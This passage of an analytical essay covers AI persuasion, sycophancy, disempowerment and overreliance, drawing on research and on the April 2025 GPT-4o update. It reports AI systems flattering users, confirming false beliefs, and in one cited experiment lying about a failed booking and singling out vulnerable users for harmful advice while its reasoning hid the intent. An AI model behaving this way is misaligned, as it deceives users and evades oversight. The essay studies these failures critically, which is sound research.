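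That depends on why a large number of facts is persuasive, which the experiments don't settle. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) mention three possibilities. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener. Either would be compatible with careful reasoning. But people may also treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, which would mean they respond more to the number of reasons than to their quality.

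The number of facts a chatbot can give for one side of an argument is very weak evidence that the side is right. It is reasonable to count facts when judging a person, because someone who can give twenty facts about a lorry charge has probably studied the subject. But a chatbot can give twenty facts for the charge and twenty against it in the same minute.

The inaccurate claims weaken the argument more. Someone who reasons impeccably from false premises hasn't governed herself very well, as in the example of the actor who posed as a shopkeeper. Listeners in the 2026 experiments couldn't tell when claims were inaccurate, so they couldn't protect themselves by discounting them. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt that the partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

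A chatbot could mislead Denise using only true claims, by telling her about each firm that closed after a similar charge and none that opened. Argyle observes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that the ideal of yielding to the better argument works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. In Lin's experiments, voters were randomly assigned a chatbot and tended to move towards the candidate it supported. Each voter may have responded sensibly to the reasons she was given, but the random assignment determined which reasons she received.

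Human advocates select their facts too. A barrister tells the jury only what helps her client, but we don't usually say that she violates the jurors' autonomy. The jurors know whose side she is on, and another barrister answers her. A chatbot that openly argues for one candidate is in much the same position if the other side has one as well. The comparison fails when someone consults a chatbot as a neutral adviser, because that person has no reason to look for the opposing case.

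The system that drafts a dozen replies and sends the one with the highest predicted effect fares worse under Klenk's test. The system scores each reply only by its predicted effect on the reader, so giving a good reason raises the score only if good reasons happen to work. By Klenk's conditions, whoever sets up such a system acts manipulatively even if it never sends a false sentence. I think this is right, and it means that one can't tell whether an argument was respectful to its reader from a transcript alone, without also knowing how the system chose it.

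Some risks of AI persuasion appear only at scale. Naaman notes in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. A popular newspaper can also change that many minds, but its readers know its politics and can buy another one. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if every campaign used the same few models, the companies behind those models could tilt the outcome by deciding which positions the models will generate arguments for.

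Relying on the same chatbot also weakens the ordinary safeguard of checking with other people. If Denise isn't sure about something she has read, she can ask Omar and two colleagues. Their mistakes are usually different from hers, so if all four agree, that is some evidence that they are right. If all four have asked the same chatbot, their agreement may be no stronger evidence than a single answer, even though it will feel like four separate opinions.

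## Chatbots that tell users what they want to hear

A chatbot can mislead Denise just by agreeing with her, even if no one has instructed it to persuade her. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. If she writes that the lorry charge will close her firm, a sycophantic chatbot agrees whatever the evidence. It may also approve of the person instead of the claim. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this social sycophancy. In the paper's example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you", which contradicts him but is probably what he hoped to hear.

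### How ratings become rewards

Much of this behaviour seems to come from training on human ratings, which typically works as follows:

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score, and a bigger gap between two scores means that people are more likely to prefer the higher-scoring answer.
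3. The chatbot writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty stops the chatbot from moving too far from its earlier version.

The usual formula for the second step is

Probability that people prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when this process makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the paper's idealised version of the third step, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β × score), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The number β measures how strongly training pushes towards high scores.

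Suppose Denise's claim about her firm is false, and that before this training the chatbot would agree with it 30% of the time and correct it 70% of the time. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, its score must be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The chatbot then agrees with her this often:

| Strength of training (β) | Raters prefer agreement 60 to 40 | Raters prefer correction 60 to 40 |
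|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 3 | 59% | 11% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |

A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the chatbot. The result also depends on how often the chatbot agreed with the false claim before training. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, training at β = 3 would have raised this to about 3%. In practice, scores vary among agreeable answers and among corrections, so strong training can favor agreement even when corrections generally score higher, if a few agreeable answers have very high scores.

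Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias is worst when users rate answers to their own prompts, since they are the most likely to share the mistake. The researchers did not test this, but if they are right, thumbs-up ratings from ordinary users are more biased toward agreement than ratings from paid strangers.

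Researchers tested how often preference models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available preference models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Generating more replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made the result more sycophantic on those prompts and more accurate on the rest. Although the preference models favoured correction on most prompts, favouring agreement on about a third is a serious flaw because users may act on the mistakes. Across all the prompts, a chatbot trained on such scores agreed with users' mistakes more often than it had before that training.

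### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Three days later, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

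OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which each looked beneficial when tested separately, together weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

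Training could come to favor flattery even if it still rewards accuracy. Suppose, as an invented example, that a correction scores 0.5 points higher than a flattering answer on the main signal, but 0.8 points lower on user ratings. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the correction comes out ahead, 0.45 to 0.08. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer comes out ahead, 0.32 to 0.30.

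Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured approval, which the update had been trained partly to increase.

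A company that trained a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings alone would be acting manipulatively by Klenk's test. The charge against OpenAI is weaker because it also rewarded correct answers. OpenAI's explanation of the flattery is also an early assessment, and the company did not report retraining the model without the user ratings to see whether the flattery disappeared.

### An early warning from simulated users

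Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when user ratings are the main reward. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers retrained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

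Within a few rounds, the model learned to get good ratings by harmful means. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When users were undecided about something harmful, such as whether to start smoking, it left out the drawbacks. In another setting, when a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure, the model claimed the booking had gone through. It also expressed strong agreement with users' political views, however extreme.

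The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having only 2% of the simulated users reward harmful answers. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful advice while treating the other 98% properly. The researchers also had a model write out its reasoning after training in which 10% of users rewarded harmful answers. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answers, but someone checking it for ill intent would have found few signs.

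Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples barely reduced the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, this stopped the lies, but the chatbot then began talking people out of their trips, for instance by bringing up the weather in New York. The standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the harm, and when only 2% of users were affected, they showed no difference between the chatbot and the original model.

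The researchers simulated these users and designed them to reward bad answers. The experiment shows what training will do if some people rate this way, but it did not measure how many do. The GPT-4o update is the best later evidence for the general worry, because real users' ratings probably helped make a widely used chatbot more sycophantic even when mixed with other rewards.

A later test was more reassuring. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues wrote 360 prompts to elicit answers that take over a user's judgement, for example by asking the model to settle a moral question for her. They generated 32 answers to each prompt with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and selected those that scored highest on an ordinary preference model, trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. This selection barely changed the share of answers that took over the user's judgement.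 A broader reward seems to prevent the extreme results of the simulations, though it doesn't remove the problem. Neither this test nor OpenAI's account addresses the possibility that a model treats a few vulnerable users differently, which averages over all users would hide.

### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

The effects on users are easiest to see in personal disputes, where people often ask for advice because they aren't sure who was right. Cheng and colleagues began by comparing 11 models with people, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often on average. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these posters had, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

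They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of four disputes taken from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set the chatbot either to endorse the participant's actions about as often as commercial models do or to disapprove of them. The table shows how approval, compared with disapproval, changed people's answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

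| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repairing the conflict included apologising or changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smaller in real conflicts, which is unsurprising because people already know the other person and have thought about what happened. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones.

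People also rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot 6–9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People put more trust in replies labelled as coming from a human, but the approval changed their view of the dispute by about as much under either label. A warm tone didn't change their judgement either.

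The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the gap may come from disapproving replies making people feel guiltier. The researchers say they left out neutral replies because readers often took them as approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had really been right, so the disapproving chatbot may have talked participants who had behaved well into apologies they didn't owe. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a chatbot's verdict changes how people see themselves than that flattery always takes them further from the truth.

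This is still a problem for autonomy, because the researchers had fixed the chatbot's attitude before it received the participant's story. If Denise falls out with Omar and asks a chatbot whether she was unfair to him, she presumably wants an answer that depends on what she did. The sycophantic replies also less often mentioned the other person or how the dispute might look to them. A friend would hear only Denise's side too, but might ask what Omar had said. Without that question, Denise considers fewer of the relevant reasons when deciding whether to apologise, while thinking she has had an outside opinion.

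The experiments measured opinions and intentions immediately after one exchange, so they don't show whether anyone's friendship suffered. The researchers also chose the disputes. Conversations that people start themselves show how often such things happen in ordinary use.

### What 1.5 million Claude conversations contained

Sharma and colleagues examined 1,499,397 conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentic, or her actions don't fit her values. A conversation is disempowering if it moves her in any of these directions. A person can lose a skill without being disempowered. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a satellite map can act on her values as well as before. Deference isn't necessarily disempowering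 either, because a person may choose to follow advice that suits her.

A transcript rarely shows what someone really values or what she does afterwards. The researchers therefore mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning features of a conversation that make it more likely. They looked for three kinds:

- **Reality distortion potential:** the AI could lead the user to false beliefs, for example by confirming an unfounded suspicion.
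- **Value judgement distortion potential:** the user hands moral judgements to the AI, such as whether she is a good person or her partner is "toxic".
- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values, such as what to write to a former partner.

Anthropic's own summary of the research uses the example of someone deciding whether to quit her job, which fits Denise well. The chatbot might give her a false idea of her chances elsewhere, get her to value a better title over work she enjoys, or write a letter in her name that leaves out her real reasons.

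The researchers also recorded four amplifying factors, which are not disempowering in themselves but might make it more likely:

- **Authority projection:** the user treats the AI as an authority over her, in severe cases as a master or a god (severe in about 1 in 3,900 conversations).
- **Attachment:** the user forms a strong emotional bond with it (1 in 1,200).
- **Reliance and dependency:** the user needs it to get through ordinary life (1 in 2,500).
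- **Vulnerability:** the user is in distress, in crisis or isolated (1 in 300).

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as technical work, which left 110,233. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe for every distortion and factor. If it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. Finally, software grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

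| Distortion | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Detected actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% | about 0.5% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | about 0.05% | about 0.5% | none |
| Action | about 0.02% | about 0.9% | 0.018% |

Roughly a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential contained signs that the user had come to believe something false. For action distortion potential, the share was about 2%. The true shares may be higher, because people who regret a message have little reason to tell the chatbot later. At a rate of 0.076%, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

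The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, although a chart in Anthropic's summary shows a figure closer to 9.5%. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, the most common topic.

The false beliefs usually began with the user, and Claude endorsed them, sometimes with words such as "CONFIRMED". Most often they were about what other people thought or felt. In the worst cases, Claude treated ordinary coincidences as proof that someone was persecuting the user, and the user's story grew more elaborate as the conversation went on. In conversations with action distortion potential, Claude usually wrote a complete script for the user. Some users asked what to send to a romantic interest, received the exact words and instructions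 on when to send them, and came back for the next message. Some of the users who later regretted such messages wrote "it wasn't me".

The decimal places overstate how certain the rates are. In a check of 50 conversations, Opus 4.5's ratings matched one person's labels exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. The 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations, or roughly 1% of those Opus 4.5 rated. If it wrongly rated 1 in 100 conversations as severe, errors could account for the entire figure, and 50 conversations are too few to rule that out. In a separate check, the filter threw out about 12% of the conversations it should have kept, so the rate could also be too low. The 0.076% is best read as a sign that severe cases occur but are rare.

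As expected, conversations with more severe amplifying factors were generally more likely to have disempowerment potential and signs of actual distortion. But Opus 4.5 rated all of these from the same transcript, so a conversation that seemed alarming overall may have received high ratings on everything.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over that period, including within the high-risk topics, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Newer models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed.

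### Why people approve of these conversations

In the same rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for each of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, would see this as an example of a general flaw. Developers assume that what users prefer in the moment is a good guide to what benefits them over time, although ratings capture relief and comfort much better than a slow loss of judgement. Sharma and colleagues consider this explanation but also suggest that many people may really want to defer. If so, overruling them in the name of their autonomy would be odd, because people can choose to defer and still be autonomous, as Sarah was when she let John choose the groceries.

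Another possible explanation for the ratings is that people with personal troubles are more grateful than people with broken code. The pattern held within every topic, which counts against this explanation. But each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody saw what Claude might have written instead. In the experiments on quarrels, researchers randomly assigned who received approval, and participants still preferred it. People therefore prefer agreement to disapproval, though the experiments don't explain why.

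The answer probably differs between the three distortions. Someone who asks whether her colleagues are plotting against her wants to know whether they are. If she gives a thumbs-up to a false yes, it is because she believes it, so her approval can't show that she wanted to be misled. The participants who called a flattering chatbot objective made a similar mistake. In these cases the rating is a poor guide to what the person wants.

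A script is different because the user can see what she is getting. A man who has never known how to word an apology may be delighted with one that says what he means, and he has gained agency. The study would still record action distortion potential if he regularly had the chatbot write such messages, because its ratings are based on how much people delegate and can't show whether the result suits them. Some of the approval these conversations receive therefore probably reflects a real wish for help. Moral questions lie in between, because a user who asks "Am I wrong?" may want a second opinion to weigh or may be avoiding the decision.

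Conversations with signs of actual action distortion received below-average approval ratings. This was almost guaranteed, because regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for. Ratings were also below average for actual distortion of value judgements, but they deserve little weight because the researchers never found a clear example to check that classifier against.

Ratings from people who had adopted false beliefs stayed above average. Collecting ratings a month later instead of immediately, to make feedback less short-sighted, would therefore not catch this kind of harm. Delayed ratings might even reward the harm, just as judging a recommender by its users' final preferences rewards it for winning them over. To detect the harm, someone would have to check the users' beliefs against the facts.

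Developers could find out how much of users' approval reflects a wish to defer by offering them a choice. They would show each user two answers to her own question, one that gives a verdict or a finished script and one that helps her work out her own, and explain the difference. She would choose which kind to get in future and could change her mind after a few weeks. If most people kept choosing scripts, developers would have good reason to provide them. Offering people false beliefs in this way would make no sense, since nobody could knowingly accept them.

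### What reduces sycophancy

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when users liked the new version. These changes address the decision that went wrong in April 2025, but OpenAI published its account before they had produced any results.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points from the reward for any answer that agrees with a false claim. In the example about Denise's firm, subtracting 0.41 would cancel the raters' bias and keep agreement at the original 30%, however strong the training, but would not lower it. They prove that a penalty of the right size changes the trained model as little as possible while keeping it from becoming more sycophantic than it was before training. The software would have to recognise that a claim is false and that an answer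 endorses it, which is difficult when an answer agrees by emphasis or omission. The researchers did not train a chatbot this way, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when software chose among several answers.

Changing how an answer is presented without changing its content looks less promising. In the experiments on quarrels, neither giving the reply a machine-like tone nor labelling it as AI-generated protected people's judgement. Cheng and colleagues suggest warning users specifically about sycophancy, but did not test this.

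Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined with each generation of models but has not disappeared, though it gives no figures. It says its safeguards mostly examine one exchange at a time, so they can miss a false belief that grows over fifty messages. It also expects less flattery to solve only part of the problem, because many users ask for verdicts and scripts and the model provides them. It is unclear how well these efforts work on the leading models of late 2026. The 11 models in the study of quarrels included GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family, and most of the Claude conversations used Sonnet 4.5, so neither study measures how often newer models flatter people.

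Tests for sycophancy also need to detect the opposite fault, which is disagreeing with users regardless of the facts. A model trained to disagree would score well on a test made up of false claims and bad behaviour, but it would be no more responsive to the facts than a sycophantic one. A fairer test would give the model the same dispute twice, once from each person's side. A sycophantic chatbot would side with the user both times, a contrary one would side against the user both times, and a useful one would reach much the same view of the dispute each time.

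## Relying on AI for thinking and for company

Even if Denise's chatbot were perfectly accurate, it could leave her less able to run her own life if it did thinking for her that she later had to do herself. Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for handing mental work to a tool or another person. Most of it is harmless, such as writing a shopping list.

Suppose Denise's firm gives her an AI tool that matches payments to invoices. At first she can do the job by hand, and the tool only saves her time. Two years later she may have lost that skill and be slow and careless without the tool. It matters more whether she would still notice if the tool credited a payment to the wrong customer, and whether she could overrule it. Noticing errors doesn't depend only on skill, since a skilled bookkeeper may approve the tool's work without reading it, and a manager who never learned bookkeeping may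 still see that a total is absurd.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance from overdependence. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output or delegating something one shouldn't. Overdependence is a lasting pattern of letting software replace one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other, so an experiment in which people miss an AI's mistakes doesn't show that they have lost any skill.

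### Colonoscopies after the AI arrived

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared adenoma detection rates in examinations done without AI during the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one adenoma.

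The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about 21% of the original rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the figure as "6%", which readers could easily mistake for the relative drop.

The comparison was not randomised, and the mix of patients changed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists, and they performed nearly twice as many of these examinations as before. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but for more than a third of patients they didn't know why the doctor had ordered the examination.

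With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still fewer than they had found unaided before it arrived. A loss of skill alone does not easily explain this. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors working without it had got worse. But the later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the detection rate with and without AI.

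A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
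|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, a drop of about 5 points is still within the margin of error. The inexperienced doctors gained more than a year of practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden some deskilling.

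The Polish study also measured doctors who were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian study measured doctors who had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have been less watchful on days without the software. That would be easier to correct than a lost skill, but no better for the patients they examined on those days.

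In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". A doctor who relies on the software to flag polyps may spend less effort spotting them and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They think this becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong, and they recommend scheduling some work with it switched off. Such a shift is plausible, but the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. The Polish researchers called their own work "hypothesis-generating" in their reply.

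### Catching the AI's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well people catch errors when checking is their whole job. They showed 2,784 Americans ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure described as correct "according to the AI". The researchers had written these suggestions themselves to control the errors. They scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

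To reject a suggestion, half of the participants only had to mark it as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right figure. Those with the extra work rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The same shift towards accepting suggestions could do real harm in a hospital, where a missed tumour is usually worse than an unnecessary second look.

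What participants understood mattered far more. They caught 82% of spelling mistakes and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. In one table the suggestion was right for a technical reason, and only 21% of participants accepted it. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth made no difference, perhaps because a bonus doesn't help people who don't know the accounting rules.

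Participants who viewed AI favourably missed more errors, but that finding is correlational and rests on the 1,230 people who had answered an earlier survey about their attitudes. The experiment also had no group that was told the same suggestions came from a person, so it can't show that people trust a machine more than a colleague. The experiment is better evidence that a human check is of little use when the checker doesn't understand the work.

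### Learning with a chatbot

A beginner who relies on AI may never gain the understanding needed to check its answers. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the fraction experiments, some participants had a sidebar with GPT-5, which had already been given each problem and its solution. The researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems.

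In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these problems, compared with 74% in the control group, and skipped 20% instead of 11%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. The second experiment replaced this test with a pretest taken without AI. The AI group then solved 71% of the problems, compared with 77% in the control group, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

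How people used the AI seems to matter. Among participants in the second experiment, the results on the final problems were:

| Use of AI | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers (61% of the AI group) | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification (27%) | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all (12%) | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, no AI offered | 77% | 7% |

Participants chose how to use the AI, so the study can't establish that asking for hints protects people. Those who ignored the AI did much better than the control group, which had no AI. Ignoring a chatbot can't plausibly improve someone's skill with fractions, so the groups probably differed in ability or motivation in ways that three easy pretest questions didn't detect.

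Fifteen minutes is also too short to lose a skill people already have. Those who copied answers had mainly missed out on practising eleven problems. Their pay didn't depend on correct answers, so skipping a hard fraction problem may have been a sensible decision as much as a loss of persistence.

School trials give stronger evidence on the effects of a tool's design, because researchers assigned the tools at random. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Compared with students without AI, those with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did not do detectably worse on the exam. Both tools raised practice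 scores, so students could not have told from those scores which one was harming their learning.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that people with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that neither this result nor the others establish a lasting loss of skill.

Several designs have produced real learning:

- *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils in British secondary schools. A tutoring model did at least as well as human tutors, although 17 expert tutors supervised it and could rewrite any message before a pupil saw it.
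- *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to AI tutoring, human tutoring or none. The AI tutors planned the lessons and wrote the exercises themselves, and students learned as much from them as from people.
- In a trial with 968 people that *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes, participants practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 SD, a large effect.

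In all of these, the learner still had to do the work. The same technology can therefore build competence or hinder it. A chatbot that gives the answer on request is closer to a solutions manual than a tutor. Some people only want the answer, and an adult who needs one fraction for a recipe has no reason to sit through a lesson.

Surveys can't settle whether AI weakens thinking more generally. In a survey of 666 people cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, those who used AI tools more scored much lower on a scale of critical thinking. But participants rated their own thinking, and the result is only a correlation. People who dislike hard thinking may use AI more, or heavy users may have become more modest about their abilities. Differences in behaviour can also reflect who chooses to use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked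 an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. But those who asked may already have found the puzzles harder.

### Autonomy within a profession

Buijsman and colleagues apply the distinction between competence and authenticity to a single field of work. A person has domain-specific autonomy if she makes decisions in that field using her own skill and values. She can lose it in that field alone, so a doctor who defers to software at work may still make her own decisions in her private life.

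Skill in this sense includes knowing when to doubt a tool. Radiologists learn to notice when a patient has failed to hold their breath during a scan, and they stop the machine. AI systems rarely give such signs of failure, and their confidence ratings can be high even when they are badly wrong. Buijsman and colleagues considered explanations of AI outputs as a remedy, but found that the popular techniques had not made users better at rejecting wrong answers.

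A professional's values may be at risk too. In one of their examples, a hiring manager who cares about fairness uses a program to cut 250 applications to a handful. If the program is biased, she acts against her values without knowing it. After some years she might also come to believe that the kind of candidate it favours is the good kind, and she would then have lost the values that could have led her to object.

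The evidence for this second step is thin. In a 2023 experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who classified medical images with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. This shows that people can keep a habit of judgement they learned from an AI after they stop using it. But the researchers tested only one unaided task, and misreading an image is very different from a change in what someone cares about.

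Buijsman and colleagues propose four kinds of safeguard:

- Warn users when the software is likely to be wrong, for instance because a case is unlike those it learned from.
- Give people and software separate tasks, so that people do more than correct a machine.
- Have professionals practise regularly without the software, as pilots do.
- Build in small delays or prompts that make users reflect on their values, and adapt the software to those values.

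Separating the tasks has the best evidence. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined each scan independently, and a flag from either led to further tests. This detected cancer better than the usual two radiologists and saved work, while the radiologist still used all her skills on every scan. Adapting software to the user's values is riskier, because a system that learns what a hiring manager already believes could end up flattering her.

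None of this helps professionals who can't safely disagree with a system's advice. NarxCare, an American system, estimates whether a patient asking for opioids may be addicted, and its data can include painkillers the patient bought for a pet. A doctor may see at once that the pet's painkillers explain the score. But doctors who prescribe more than the system advises risk being labelled overprescribers and losing their licences. More training wouldn't help such a doctor, because she is already competent to check the advice but lacks the agency to refuse it.

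### Skills people can afford to lose

One might object that people have always given up skills they no longer needed without becoming less self-governing. Hardly anyone can now light a fire without matches, for example. Buijsman and colleagues accept this point for mental arithmetic and even for some programming, because losing control of a small task can give a person more control over her larger goals.

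Satellite navigation supports the objection. If Denise can no longer find her way across the county from memory, she has lost a skill, but she still chooses where to go and can notice and correct a mistake. She will know within the hour whether she has arrived. A mistake delays her by a few minutes, and she can then ask someone or buy a map.

The same loss would matter more to her friend Omar, who drives a lorry. A navigation app made for cars doesn't account for his vehicle's height, so it could direct him to a bridge that is too low. He can safely forget the route as long as he can still recognise a road that his lorry shouldn't be on.

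Mistakes in a doctor's diagnosis, unlike those on Denise's drive, can stay hidden. If the software misses a growth and the doctor has stopped looking for herself, she and the patient may not learn of it for years. The patient's autonomy is also at stake, because he consents to treatment, or goes home relieved, believing that someone competent has checked.

This argument would no longer apply if software became so accurate that doctors who overruled it were usually wrong. Patients would then do better if doctors stopped second-guessing it, and doctors might no longer need the skill of spotting polyps, just as most people no longer need to know how to light a fire. But hospitals would still need people to audit the software's results and notice if it began to fail, for example by following up patients whom it had cleared.

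Ibrahim and colleagues think that chatbots threaten a broader range of skills than calculators did. A calculator replaces one well-defined skill and almost never errs, whereas people use chatbots for reasoning, writing and judgement at once, often with less reliable results. Better models should ease the worry about reliability but not the one about breadth, because people use general judgement to decide what to delegate and whether the results suit them. Denise can let software balance the books and check the result against her bank statement. If she lets a chatbot decide whether her job is worth keeping, she has no comparable record to check, and if she has lost the habit of asking herself what she wants, she may not notice that the decision leaves it out.

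This argument is still speculative. The trials cover fractions, coding and polyp detection, and none has followed people for years to see whether they became worse at deciding how to live.

### Company from a chatbot

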